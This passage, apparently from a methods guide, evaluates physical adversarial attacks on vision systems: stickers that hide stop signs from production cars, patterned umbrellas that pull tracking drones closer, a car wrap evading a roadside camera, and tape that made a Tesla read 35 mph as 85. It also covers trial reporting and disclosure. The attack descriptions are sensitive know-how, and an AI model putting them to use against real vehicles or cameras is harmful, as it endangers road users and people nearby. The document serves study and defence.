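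If frames are independent, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time per frame has a $0.9^{20}$ chance, or about 12%, of hiding it in all 20 frames. A false sign that works 10% of the time per frame has a $1-0.9^{20}$ chance, or about 88%, of being detected at least once. To succeed in nine approaches out of ten, the hiding attack would need a per-frame rate of 99.5%, and the false sign 11%.

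However, neighbouring frames of a real video aren't independent. The next table uses the same per-frame rates but changes how the 20 frames depend on one another.

| Frames | Hiding at 90% per frame | False sign at 10% per frame |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 12% | 88% |
| Four groups of five, each succeeding or failing together | 66% | 34% |
| All 20 succeeding or failing together | 90% | 10% |

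Correlation between frames makes it easier to hide a sign and harder to show the car a false one. If the frames are fully correlated, the car's memory has no effect on either attack.

The result also depends on how long the car has to see a sign before remembering it. The shortest display in the parking test was one second, or 20 frames at 20 frames a second, so the test doesn't show that a single frame is enough. If the car needed three detections in a row, and frames were independent, the advantage would reverse, with the same hiding attack succeeding about 98% of the time and the same false sign less than 2%.

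Wang and colleagues build this minimum viewing time into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, which show a false sign:

$$\mathrm{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_{\mathrm{HA}}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SysAA} = 1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_{\mathrm{AA}}^{\,i}\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance at which the model first detects an unaltered sign, and $n$ is now the number of equal ranges the tester divides that distance into. The per-frame success rates in range $i$ are $f_{\mathrm{HA}}^{\,i}$ and $f_{\mathrm{AA}}^{\,i}$, $v$ is the car's speed, and $t$ is the shortest time the car needs to memorise a sign. The car travels $vt$ metres in that time, so it gets $d/vt$ chances to memorise the sign during the approach. The formulas treat all frames within one chance as succeeding or failing together, and different chances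 as independent.

The team applied SysHA to printed stop-sign attacks that were filmed outdoors at up to 30 m and tested on the models used to compute them. They averaged the score over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second.

| Attack | Average per-frame success | Weakest 5 m range | SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign sticker | 56.8% | 10.0% (5–10 m) | 6.6% |
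| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 56.6% (5–10 m) | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 3.1% (15–20 m) | 5.2% |

The sticker attack worked in almost every frame beyond 20 m, but this makes little difference if the car detects the sign at 8 m. For the same reason, a best-window score is a poor measure of how well an attack hides a sign from a car that stores its detections. The paper describes these per-frame averages as similar to the published ones, but the Jia attack is an exception. Its rate of 47.5% is less than half of the 98.7% in the rerun, perhaps because the distances were different.

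SysHA depends heavily on $t$, the time the car needs to memorise a sign, which nobody outside the carmaker knows. With the Zhao attack's rates at 30 mph, the formula gives about 70% if $t$ is one second, 50% if it is half a second, and 0.1% if it is 0.05 seconds. The reported 45.1% is an average over $t$, which hides this variation.

The formula predicts much more success for false signs than for hiding real ones. The appearing attack by Zhao and colleagues had a lower per-frame success rate than their hiding attack, but it scored 87.6% on SysAA against the hiding attack's 45.1% on SysHA. On six models that the team hadn't used to compute the patterns, the scores were 64.2% and 12.4%. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding attacks on the cars, so they didn't check this prediction.

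The choice of measure can also change which improvements look worthwhile. One technique from *Seeing isn't Believing* combines a pattern for short distances with one for long distances. It raised the per-frame success of a false stop sign from under 70% to over 80%, but raised SysAA only from 98.2% to 100%.

### Why the attacks might have failed

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the low success rate on the cars, but it can't be the only one. C1 showed no sign of a memory after 20 seconds and still resisted all six attacks, although it may have a shorter memory that the test would have missed. C2 remembers stop signs and was the only car the attacks fooled. Four cars are too few to show how much memory matters.

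The low speed also makes the result hard to apply to ordinary roads. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph and less than four at 30 mph, so a car that remembers detections gets six times as many chances to detect the sign at the lower speed. By the SysHA formula, the Zhao attack's 70% success rate at 30 mph falls to 12% at 5 mph if the car needs one second. The real drop is probably smaller, since detection attempts closer together are more alike, but the rooftop test may still have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic.

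The effects of transfer between models and differences between cameras are even harder to separate, and they can combine. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* points out that patches trained on low-resolution images often lose their effect on high-resolution ones, and the tester doesn't know what resolution a car's model receives.

Bad printing could also explain some of the failures. The two patterns that fooled C2 survived printing, but none of the six speed-limit patterns worked on any car. The paper doesn't report how often those six fooled their own surrogates in the rooftop light, so the printed patterns may not have worked even on those models. Maps can't explain the failures, because no map includes a temporary sign on a parking roof. On a real road, a map could still defeat an otherwise successful attack, though Wang and colleagues found no evidence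 that the brands they tested use maps this way.

The team reports no drives with an unoptimised sticker, so the successes may only show that C2 has trouble with partly covered stop signs. The four stickers that didn't hide the sign make this less likely, but they had different patterns and may not have covered the same amount of the sign.

A few additions to the trial would separate some of these causes:

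| Additional test | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Mount a second camera beside the car's own and run the surrogate on its footage | Whether the print works at all in that light |
| Drive past the sign with an unoptimised sticker of the same size and shape | Whether covering the sign is enough |
| Repeat the drives at a higher speed on a closed track | Whether extra time to detect the sign defeats the attack |
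| Uncover the attacked sign for only part of the approach | Where the attack fails |

The last test uses the car's memory of signs. The tester uncovers an attacked speed-limit sign while the car drives from 30 m to 25 m away, then covers it again and lets the car pass. If the limit appears on the dashboard, the car must have detected the sign in that stretch. Repeating this for each stretch shows roughly how the attack's effect varies with distance, even though the tester cannot see what the car detects in a single frame. Each stretch has to last longer than the car needs to memorise a sign, which the tester can check with an unaltered sign.

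### Drones and a roadside camera

A more recent product test found a higher success rate. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) attacked camera drones that follow a person automatically. These drones typically maintain their distance by keeping the box around the person the same size in the picture. The researchers printed umbrellas with patterns that make the tracker lock on to a small part of the umbrella. The box shrinks, and the drone flies closer to restore its size. The researchers flew each of three commercial drones ten times.

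| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

Unlike in the cars, an error in these products can build on itself, which helps the attack. A wrong box changes where the drone flies, and that changes the next picture. The DJI Mini 4 Pro's controller also displays the tracker's box, so Xie and colleagues recorded the screen and confirmed that the box had shrunk before the drone approached. With ten flights each, the rates are imprecise, and a measured rate of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

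Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern looks like a standing person, so it is unclear whether the optimisation mattered. In digital tests on the tracker it was computed for, this kind of pattern scored 42.0%, while a plain photograph of the tracked person printed on the umbrella scored 46.3%. Xie and colleagues don't report flying the drones with such a photograph, which would have been the most useful control. They also found that crouching so that the umbrella covers the whole body increases the success rate, so a team reproducing the attack has to copy the person's posture as well as the print.

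Their tests on academic trackers succeeded every time at the 9 m limit, compared with 60% for the DJI Mini 4 Pro. This comparison makes the academic result look better than it was, because the researchers carried the drone forward by hand until the box had regained its original size, and some trials started 6 m away, already inside the limit.

At the Def Con security conference in August 2026, security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota Yaris covered in a computed pattern past a roadside camera made by Flock, whose products read number plates and identify vehicles. He says the camera recorded the car but didn't classify it as a car. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) notes that this was a single test and that the video of it wasn't yet public. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Assodigitale's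 *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that the camera's alert logs are also unpublished. Neither report describes a pass by the same car without the wrap, so a missing alert could come from the camera's settings or position.

Swearingen's project has published many more digital results, but these used simulated printing and full access to the models' weights. Its best result on a detector extracted from a real camera was 148 misses in 240 tests, or 61.7%. Using an extracted detector removes some of the uncertainty about the model, but not about the print or the camera. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that a pattern that beats one model often fails on several others.

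A product can also change between two tests. Schneier (2026) warns in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* that a new software version may defeat a pattern that worked on the old one. The tester should record the version before and after the trial, switch off automatic updates if possible, and test the bare object again at the end. A second team that gets a different result on a newer version needs a product with the old software to tell whether the update caused the difference.

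## Reporting the result so that others can check it

A later team can look for a product with the same software version only if the first team recorded it. They also need details of the paper, the lamp and the rest of the print-and-capture chain. Most of these details take seconds to note during a trial but are hard to recover a year later, after someone has thrown the print away and the phone's software has updated.

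### A minimum record

The record below is for an invented indoor test of the stop-sign sticker. The team took 60 triplets of photographs, each with one of the bare sign, one of the control and one of the sticker.

| Entry | Why others need it | Invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern file and physical size | A screenshot or a rescaled print is a different pattern | Original PNG, 1,600 × 400 pixels per bar, with checksum. Printed bars measure 39.9 × 10.0 cm. First pattern computed, no others tried |
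| Printer, ink, paper, finish and colour settings | They determine which colours reach the paper | Inkjet model and firmware, maker's ink, 200 g matt paper, no laminate, maker's profile, colorimetric intent, scaling off. Four copies |
| Photographed colour chart | It shows what the printer, lamp and camera together do to known colours | 216 colours, photographed at the start and end of each session. Median ΔE00 from the file 11.8 |
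| Camera, exposure, white balance and file format | Two cameras give the model different pixels | Phone model and software version, 1/100 s, ISO 100, focus and white balance locked, raw file and JPEG |
| Light level and spectrum | Bright light can clip the image, and two inks can match under one lamp only | Two LED panels, 480–520 lux across the sticker, spectrum file attached |
| Distance and angle | They set how much of the pattern the camera resolves | 3, 4.5, 6, 7.5 and 9 m, within 2° of straight on. Each bar is 60 pixels wide at 3 m and 20 at 9 m, measured at the model's input |
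| Model weights, preprocessing and threshold | Each can change the count on the same photographs | YOLO v2 weights with checksum, resized to 608 × 608 by averaging, threshold 0.25 |
| Every trial, with exclusions and failures | Others can recount | 60 triplets. Two excluded for blur before detection, three ineligible because the detector missed the bare sign. In the other 55, the sticker hid the sign 33 times and the control 3 times |

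A checksum is a short code calculated from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, so a second team can use it to confirm that they have the same file. A team that withholds its pattern for safety can still publish the pattern's checksum.

From the counts, a reader can work out that the sticker succeeded in 60.0% of eligible triplets and the control in 5.5%, a net success of 54.5 percentage points. The reader can also check that excluding the two blurred triplets made little difference. If the detector had found the bare sign in both, the sticker's success rate would have been between 33 of 57 (57.9%) and 35 of 57 (61.4%).

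If nobody noted a detail, the team should write "not recorded", because an empty cell could also mean that the detail didn't apply. For a product test, the entry for the model should give the product's name, its software version and what the team counted as a failure.

### What five papers state

The next table compares the physical tests in five papers from 2024 to 2026 with this record, using only the main text of each paper. A dash means the main text doesn't give that detail for the physical test, although a supplement, appendix or code repository may.

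| Entry | Shrestha and colleagues | Wei and colleagues | *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* | Zhu and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Files in a repository | 300 × 300 pixels, code promised | Pictured | 300 × 300 pixels | Pictured |
| Physical size | 2.0 m design, printed at reduced scale | A fifth of the person's height | – | – | – |
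| Printer and paper | – | – | Screen instead of a print | – | Paper |
| Colour check | 216-colour chart, scanned | – | – | – | Learned colour map |
| Camera | Automatic exposure | Six models named | – | – | Refers to the robot model's official set-up |
| Light | Three conditions, indoors and on a driveway | – | Controlled laboratory light | Indoors and outdoors | – |
| Distance and angle | Equivalent to 11.6–49.0 m, nearly overhead | – | 2–9 m, up to 45° sideways and 20° vertically | Various viewpoints | Refers to the official set-up |
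| Model and threshold | RetinaNet, 0.5 | YOLOv5, 0.25 | YOLOv2, scores instead of a threshold | – | GraspVLA |
| Control | Bare vehicle | Random noise, and a person with no patch | Blank screen and random pattern | Scene without the patch | – |
| Result | 0 of 21 pairs | Rates from 20 images per camera | Average scores in graphs | Example photographs | 13 and 5 of 15, 19 and 17 of 50 |
| Exclusions | Three pairs, with reason and outcomes | – | Mentions tests left out | – | – |

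Wei and colleagues identify their cameras and give enough numbers to reconstruct the counts, while the screen study describes viewpoint most precisely. Shrestha and colleagues don't name their printer, but they archived the colours they measured from it, which another team can compare with measurements of its own chart. Those measurements are more useful than a model name because two printers of the same model may use different ink or paper.

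None of the five papers gives a light level in lux in its main text. A second team repeating the screen study could put its camera in the same place, but would have to guess how bright the room was. Five papers are too few, and their tests too different, to show how common such gaps are across the field.

### How selection inflates a claim

A complete record of one patch can still mislead if the team tried ten and reported only the best. Suppose the team tests each patch in 20 independent trials, and none of the ten is better than the control. Each patch, like the control, hides the sign in 10% of trials on average because it covers part of the sign.

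On average, a patch succeeds twice. But the best of the ten succeeds 4.2 times on average, a rate of 21%, so it seems to beat the control by 11 percentage points although its pattern does nothing. The probability that the best of $m$ patches reaches at least $k$ successes is

$$P(\text{best} \ge k) = 1 - F(k-1)^m$$

where $F(k-1)$ is the probability that a single patch succeeds at most $k-1$ times.

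| Successes in 20 trials | Chance for one patch | Chance for the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 32% | 98% |
| At least 4 | 13% | 76% |
| At least 5 | 4% | 36% |
| At least 6 | 1% | 11% |

Five successes would be fairly good evidence that a patch chosen in advance does better than 10%, but they are weak evidence if the patch is the best of ten. Researchers can correct for this by testing the chosen patch again and reporting the new trials separately, along with the number of patches tried. In this example, its expected score in the new trials is 2 out of 20. Real patches differ in strength, and an attacker would pick the best one, but its first score probably still overstates how well it works.

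Showing only the best two seconds of a 20-second video similarly exaggerates how well the attack works, because the team chooses among at least ten stretches. The exaggeration can be worse than with separate trials, because neighbouring frames tend to succeed or fail together. A caption should give the clip's start and end times and the success rate for the whole video.

Example pictures can mislead even when a paper also gives the success rates. In one figure from the six-camera study, AdvPatch works only on the Samsung phone, and the caption describes it as effective only on Samsung devices. In the full trial, however, it hid the person in 4 of 20 Samsung photographs and 7 of 20 Canon photographs. Wei and colleagues also conclude from another set of examples that their patch without adversarial optimisation works better than the one without the ISP model, but the first succeeded 82 times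 out of 120 and the second 84. Readers can correct both statements only because the paper also reports the success rates.

Shrestha and colleagues present their examples more carefully than Zhu and colleagues do. One of their figures shows three simulated views in which the attack succeeded. In the caption, they explain that they drew these from 181 successes among 1,800 eligible views, and that the figure shows what a failure of the model looks like, not how often it happens. Zhu and colleagues give no such numbers with the photographs of AdvAD, their driving patch. A patch that works in one of every 20 photographs would still produce about ten good pictures from 200 attempts, so readers can't tell from the AdvAD photographs whether the attack is strong or weak.

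A picture can also make a partial success look complete. In the robot-arm experiment by Huang and colleagues, the printed patch changed the robot's reasoning for at least one step in 13 of 15 trials, but the robot completed the knife task in only 5. A still image of the robot planning to reach for the knife could come from any of the 13.

Because Huang and colleagues report counts, readers can also check their comparison of two versions of the patch. In a second test, the patch lay under the objects like a tablecloth. A version optimised pixel by pixel succeeded in 19 of 50 trials, and a version designed to look more natural succeeded in 17 of 50. They conclude that the natural-looking version largely keeps the attack's strength. If the trials were independent, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 23 percentage points to a gain of about 15. The conclusion may be right,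 but 50 trials of each version are too few to establish it.

Leaving out whole experiments is harder for a reader to notice. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* criticises earlier studies for presenting "isolated success cases", yet mentions its own physical transfer tests without giving the scores. For its tests with real people, the paper does include a figure showing that the patches failed in most of the positions and rotations tried.

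Selection can also happen even if no team hides a result from its own paper. If ten teams each test one worthless patch in 20 trials, and each team publishes only if it gets at least five successes, there is a 36% chance that at least one team publishes a positive paper. Its readers would have no way of knowing about the other tests.

### Errors that look like results

Even a team that reports every trial can publish wrong numbers. While building the software for their trial with model vehicles, Shrestha and colleagues found four faults that each produced a plausible but wrong value instead of an error message. The last column below suggests a record that could expose each fault.

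| Fault | Value at risk | Record that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The software chose the wrong method for calculating the camera's position from three printed markers | Distance and angle | A tape-measured distance and the original photograph |
| It failed to read the lens data stored in the photograph and silently assumed a field of view | Distance | The original file, with its data intact |
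| It took the decal's size from a settings file instead of from the patch itself | Printed size | A ruler in the photograph |
| It looked for markers using default settings that fail at the marker size the procedure calls for | Distance and angle | The photograph with the detected markers drawn on it |

The second fault shows how far such an error can travel. The distance to an object is

$$d = \frac{f\,L}{L_{\text{px}}}$$

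where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $L$ is the object's real length and $L_{\text{px}}$ is its length in the image. Suppose a model car 20 cm long covers 1,000 pixels and the true focal length is 3,000 pixels. The camera is then 60 cm away. If the software assumes a focal length of 2,400 pixels, it reports 48 cm. At a scale where 60 cm stands for an altitude of 35 m, the reported altitude would be 28 m.

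Altitudes of 28 m and 35 m both look reasonable in a table, but they lead to different conclusions. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the attack succeeded in 69% of nearly overhead views between 19 and 30 m and 18% between 30 and 40 m. A failed trial at 35 m would be unsurprising, but if the table mistakenly listed it at 28 m, it would look like evidence that the simulation was wrong. Altitude also determined which pairs of photographs counted towards the published bound, so an error could have brought in the excluded pairs, including the only physical success.

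Original photographs also let Shrestha and colleagues correct for the badly assembled frame of position markers, which they couldn't have done with only a table of distances. The frame should have been as wide as it was tall, but in the photographs its width was only 0.55 times its height at every distance.

Logs of the settings can also reveal mismatched comparisons. In an earlier version of Shrestha and colleagues' study, the two patches in the main comparison differed in colour but also in other ways, including the task and the length of the optimisation. Earlier versions also scored some runs on every fourth view and others on every sixth or eighth, so their success rates weren't comparable. The researchers later replaced the mismatched comparison and rescored nearly all the runs on the full set of 2,534 views.

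Saving the settings isn't always enough. One step in their software reduces the measured colours to eight inks, and it makes random choices without a fixed seed, so two runs with the same settings used slightly different inks. A team should save each step's output as well as its settings.

A team running a photographic trial should keep the raw files, the images that went into the model, and a log with one row per photograph. Each row should give the file name, time, print number, distance and any reason for exclusion. The team should also save every box the detector returned, including those with very low confidence, so that others can apply a different threshold. At 25 MB per raw file, the 180 photographs in the invented test take up only about 4.5 GB.

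### What conference checks can verify

Wei and colleagues' paper includes the checklist that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, used in 2024. It has 15 questions, which the researchers answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and a short justification. Several bear on whether others can repeat a result:

| Subject | What the 2024 checklist asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducing the main results | Enough information to do so, whether or not the researchers release code |
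| Code and data | If released, the exact commands and software environment, and a list of experiments that the scripts leave out |
| Settings | All the training and test details needed to understand the results |
| Uncertainty | Error bars or similar, with the source of variation they cover |
| Computing resources | The computing power used, and whether the project needed more for experiments that aren't in the paper |

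Under the guidelines, reviewers can't reject a paper just because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. The guidelines also tell reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, which removes one reason to hide a failed test.

The checklist has no questions about printers, cameras or lamps. The question on computing resources comes closest to covering unpublished failures, because it gives failed experiments as an example. But it covers the computing power they used, not their results, and an afternoon of failed camera tests uses almost no computing power.

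The answers also show that a "yes" can mean little for a physical test. Wei and colleagues answer "yes" on reproducibility, although the paper's main text doesn't give the printer, paper, light level or distance. They answer "yes" on open code because they planned to release it after acceptance. They also answer "yes" on uncertainty. The paper gives means and standard deviations for a digital test with 50 simulated camera settings, but only a single percentage for each patch on each real camera.

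An artifact review goes further than a checklist because reviewers examine the code and data themselves. For a physical attack, they can run the model on the saved photographs to check the published counts, and they can recompute the pattern and test it digitally. But they can't tell from the files alone whether the team printed the published pattern, measured the distance correctly or submitted every photograph it took.

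The team can make some of this easier to check by including a ruler and a colour chart in the picture as evidence of the print's size and colours. Cameras usually number their files in order, so an unedited sequence makes missing photographs noticeable, though someone could rename the files to hide the gaps. The team could also send the reviewers a print and a control to scan and photograph with their own camera. If the attack worked there, it would be stronger evidence than any checklist answer, though a failure could come from the reviewers' camera or light.

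## Telling manufacturers and the public

A team that has fooled a product with a printed pattern has to decide whom to tell and when. The standard procedure in software security is coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately, the supplier confirms it and prepares a fix, and the details are published once users can install the fix. If the supplier does nothing, the finder usually publishes after a deadline, often 90 days. The private period keeps the details from attackers while users are unprotected, and the deadline gives the supplier a reason to act.

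Suppose someone finds that a photo viewer crashes whenever a file name is longer than 255 characters, and sends the supplier a file that triggers the crash. The supplier opens the file, sees the crash and corrects the line that should have checked the length. The finder then opens the same file in the new version and confirms that the viewer no longer crashes.

### Where a printed attack fits badly

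YOLO v2 misses the stop sign with the sticker on it because millions of learned numbers together produce a low score, so there is no equivalent of that faulty line. Its developers could retrain it on photographs of the sticker, but an attacker could then compute a new sticker against the retrained model. Retraining may also change how the model handles ordinary signs, so a carmaker would have to repeat its safety tests before sending out an update.

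It isn't obvious who should get the report. The stop-sign sticker sometimes fooled Faster R-CNN as well as YOLO v2, so one pattern can concern several developers. A car's camera and its software may come from a supplier whose name the tester doesn't know.

The manufacturer may also be unable to repeat the result. If the team sends only the pattern file, the engineers' own print may not work, and they may close the report. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance cameras, asks on its reporting page for the affected product and versions, a detailed description and any known exploits. That would be enough for the photo viewer, but for a sticker the team should also send the print that worked, the control, the trial record and video of the dashboard, including the drives in which the attack failed.

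The researchers and the manufacturer also need to agree on what counts as a repair. An updated car may have learned to resist only the original print, so the retest should include several newly computed patterns.

### What official bodies say

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helps finders and suppliers handle flaws that affect many products. In March 2020, CERT/CC published a note on models trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. CERT/CC classed these models' weakness to adversarial inputs as a vulnerability in the algorithm itself and said it knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adding ordinary safeguards around the model, and training and testing models on adversarial examples, which makes attacks harder without ruling them out. It also warned that filtering the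 input, or hiding the information attackers use to compute a pattern, doesn't work against an attacker who expects it.

CERT/CC's note describes no specific product, so CERT/CC notified no suppliers. Every field behind the note's severity score of 0 is blank, so the score is better read as "not scored" than as "harmless". The note's formal definition covers only changes smaller than a chosen limit, which would leave out a bold sticker, but its examples are broader. They include printed spectacle frames and stickers on a road surface that made a Tesla change lanes on a closed course. A team can cite the note as evidence that the general weakness is well known, but a carmaker couldn't use it to work out what to repair.

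NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning provides standard terms for a report, but not a procedure for reporting. In these terms, the stop-sign sticker is an evasion attack because it alters the input to a trained model rather than corrupting the training data, as a poisoning attack would.

Legal duties fall mainly on manufacturers. UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU and Japan apply, requires carmakers to monitor and respond to cyber threats and vulnerabilities. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of many connected products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting, but it excludes cars that fall under the EU's vehicle-safety rules. Neither sets a timetable for researchers to publish an adversarial sticker that has worked only in their own tests.

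### Four unnamed carmakers

Wang and colleagues tested printed attacks on four production cars and told all four manufacturers the results. They say their agreement with the companies included anonymity. Their paper doesn't report a reply or a repair from any manufacturer, so readers can't tell whether the company that made C2, the one vulnerable car, repeated the test, disputed it or changed anything.

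The team hid the names by publishing a list of five models, four of which it had tested, and covering the cars in its photographs. A random guess from the list has a one in five chance of picking C2. The paper also gives the kinds of sign that each car recognises, which could narrow the choice for anyone who compares the five owner's manuals. The list also casts some suspicion on three models that resisted every attack and one that the team never tested.

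The study also shows how withholding a car's identity makes it harder for other researchers to interpret results. In their slides, Wang and colleagues criticise earlier work for testing a single car, "sometimes even an unknown one". They were referring to results like that of Jia and colleagues, whose attack had fooled an unidentified commercial car but failed on all four cars Wang's team tested. Both results could be right if the unidentified car was a different model from those four. If it was one of the four models, a software update, the print or the light might explain the difference. Nobody outside the two teams can check, and the same now applies to C2.

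### Tape on a speed-limit sign

In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the security company McAfee identified the cars, camera and chip it had tested. The cars were a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X, both with Tesla's first generation of driver-assistance hardware, which included a Mobileye camera built around the EyeQ3 chip.

They started with four computed stickers that made the camera read a 35 mph sign as 85 mph. They then removed stickers to find when the attack would fail, but the car's display kept showing the wrong limit. Eventually, they needed only a strip of black electrical tape, about 2 inches long, that extended the middle bar of the 3. The tape isn't strictly an adversarial example, because nobody computed it. Because it worked, it's also unclear whether the computed patterns on the original stickers had any effect. A test with plain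 stickers in the same places would have helped answer that.

To show an effect on driving, the researchers used a feature that set the cruise control to the limit the camera had read. The car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the driver braked well before it reached that speed. This seemed to work only the first time the driver engaged the feature by double-tapping the cruise-control lever. McAfee calls the misreading highly reproducible. Its article gives no rate, but McAfee also published a table of its tests and conditions. The tape didn't cause a misreading in a 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newest camera, though McAfee says this test was very limited.

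McAfee told Tesla about its findings on 27 September 2019 and Mobileye on 3 October, under a policy of 90 days' notice. It published them on 19 February 2020, 145 days after telling Tesla and 139 days after telling Mobileye. According to McAfee, both companies were interested and grateful, but neither had announced plans to fix the existing hardware. Mobileye said that its newer cameras handled such signs.

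The companies were less receptive in public. Mobileye argued that the altered sign could fool human drivers too, and that it had designed the system to assist a driver, not to drive the car, Beene reported in *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (2020). Tesla didn't answer his questions. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour*, Tesla had acknowledged the findings and said it would not fix the problem in that generation of hardware.

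We could test Mobileye's first argument by showing drivers the sign for one second and asking them for the number. McAfee reports that many people who saw the sign didn't realise that anyone had altered it, but they could have read it as either 35 or 85. Even if many drivers said 85, a person knows that 85 mph is an unlikely limit on an ordinary street, whereas the car accepted it.

The delay gave both companies time to check their newer products and prepare a response, but it did not lead to a repair for the affected cars. When the hardware can't be fixed, a disclosure date tied to a patch may never arrive. It makes more sense to tie the date to something the company can do, such as warning owners or switching off the feature that adopts the speed limit.

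Mobileye says on its reporting page that it "does not allow public disclosure of any identified vulnerabilities". Coordinated disclosure ends in publication, so a team should agree on a publication date with a company in writing before accepting its terms.

### What withholding protects

The case for withholding details is strongest when a pattern works on a product people rely on. The car C2 failed to detect two of Wang and colleagues' signs in every drive. Anyone with the files for those signs and the car's name would need only a printer to create a hazard at a real junction.

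*Hacking AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that code for attacking machine-learning systems has already spread widely. That is a good reason not to withhold a general method, but it's a weaker argument for publishing a particular pattern. Most of Wang and colleagues' patterns failed on the cars, so knowing which one works saves an attacker a lot of testing.

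Withholding only the pattern files or only the model's name gives limited protection. An attacker who had the files would have five models to try. One who knew the name could recompute patterns from the published methods, and two of the six that Wang and colleagues made for C2's stop-sign function worked. A photograph is less useful to an attacker than a file, at least for clothing, where Niederhut's copies from screenshots never hid anyone. McAfee's tape can be copied from a one-sentence description, so only the idea itself could have been withheld.

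Withholding C2's name and the two patterns gives this protection but also prevents outside checks. With that information, another team could spend an afternoon driving C2 past an unoptimised sticker, a control the study lacks. C2's owners also don't know to watch for stop signs more carefully, and its manufacturer faces less pressure to act than Tesla and Mobileye did.

### Options between secrecy and full release

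| Option | Who can check the result | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Release to reviewers in confidence | A few people, before publication | Reviewers may have no access to the car, and readers must trust them |
| Delayed release | Anyone, after a fixed date | The product's software may have changed, while old hardware stays on the road |
| Third-party test | A laboratory with the real print and the named product | Cost, and who controls publication of the report |
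| Harmless pattern with the same printing properties | Anyone, immediately | It checks the printing and the camera, not the attack |

Confidential release works best for digital claims, because a reviewer can't easily get the car and parking roof needed to test a physical one. Delayed release suits flaws that an update can fix, provided the team publishes the pattern's checksum with the paper.

A third-party test comes closest to a real retest while keeping the pattern private. Car suppliers already use outside laboratories. Mobileye, for example, says that six independent laboratories in five European countries tested its speed-limit software against EU requirements. Meeting those requirements doesn't rule out a sticker hiding a sign from the software, but a laboratory with a suitable car and track could add attacked signs and controls to its tests. To make the result credible, the research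 team and the manufacturer should agree beforehand that the laboratory will publish its counts whatever the outcome. The laboratory could leave the manufacturer's name out of the public report and give it to the safety regulator.

A harmless pattern is cheaper and serves a different purpose. The team can make one by cutting the digital sticker into squares and shuffling them. Two bars of 40 × 10 cm give 32 squares with 5 cm sides. Shuffling preserves the colours, the amount of ink and the fine detail inside each square, but removes the large-scale arrangement. Some of the effect may survive within the squares, so the team should check that the shuffled version hides the sign no more often than an ordinary control.

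The team can then publish the shuffled file with the results of its own print checks. If a second team's print doesn't match those results, its printer isn't ready for a confidential test of the real pattern. The shuffled pattern can't confirm that the original attack worked, so it can't replace a third-party test.

### Tracing a press account to its paper

Public claims about these attacks are often stronger than the claims in the papers. In a press release about the study by Wang and colleagues, UC Irvine (2025) announced that its researchers had shown for the first time that stickers on stop or speed-limit signs "can confuse self-driving vehicles". The release names the conference where the team presented the work, so readers can find the paper and compare each claim with the tests on the cars.

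| Claim in the release | What the team tested on the cars |
|---|---|
| Stickers confuse self-driving vehicles | Production cars with a person driving, at 5 mph on an empty parking roof in sunshine |
| They work on stop or speed-limit signs | One car missed two of six attacked stop signs. No car missed an attacked speed-limit sign in 54 drives |
| They make nonexistent signs appear to some vehicles | Only attacks that hide real signs |
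| They can cause emergency braking and speeding | Whether the dashboard showed the sign |
| A computer with a graphics card, free software and a colour printer are enough | 28 of 30 combinations failed |

The claim about nonexistent signs has some basis in the team's formula and its tests on academic models, but the release presents a prediction about cars as a demonstrated result. The release does mention that the cars' memory makes hiding a sign harder. It also quotes one of the researchers on Waymo's robotaxis and Tesla's Autopilot, although the study tested no robotaxis and doesn't name its four cars, so readers can't tell whether one was a Tesla.

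These omissions began in the university's own release, which quotes two of the researchers, and not with careless reporters. Four months later, the Japanese research agency NEDO (2025) summarised the release in its overseas bulletin and repeated the claim that self-driving cars could be made to detect signs that weren't there.

The same thing happened to earlier studies. SC Media's *Subtle manipulation of street signs can fool self-driving cars, researchers report* claimed that researchers had "tricked self-driving cars" in 100% of test cases, but that 2017 work on altered stop signs used a classifier the researchers had trained, not any car's vision system. Morris (2017), in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, included that caveat and quoted the researchers' warning that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars". In the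 McAfee case, MIT Technology Review wrote that both Teslas "sped up 50 miles per hour" but did not mention that the driver braked. The Register's *Researchers trick Tesla into massively breaking the speed limit* (2020) likewise described a car speeding up to 85 mph.

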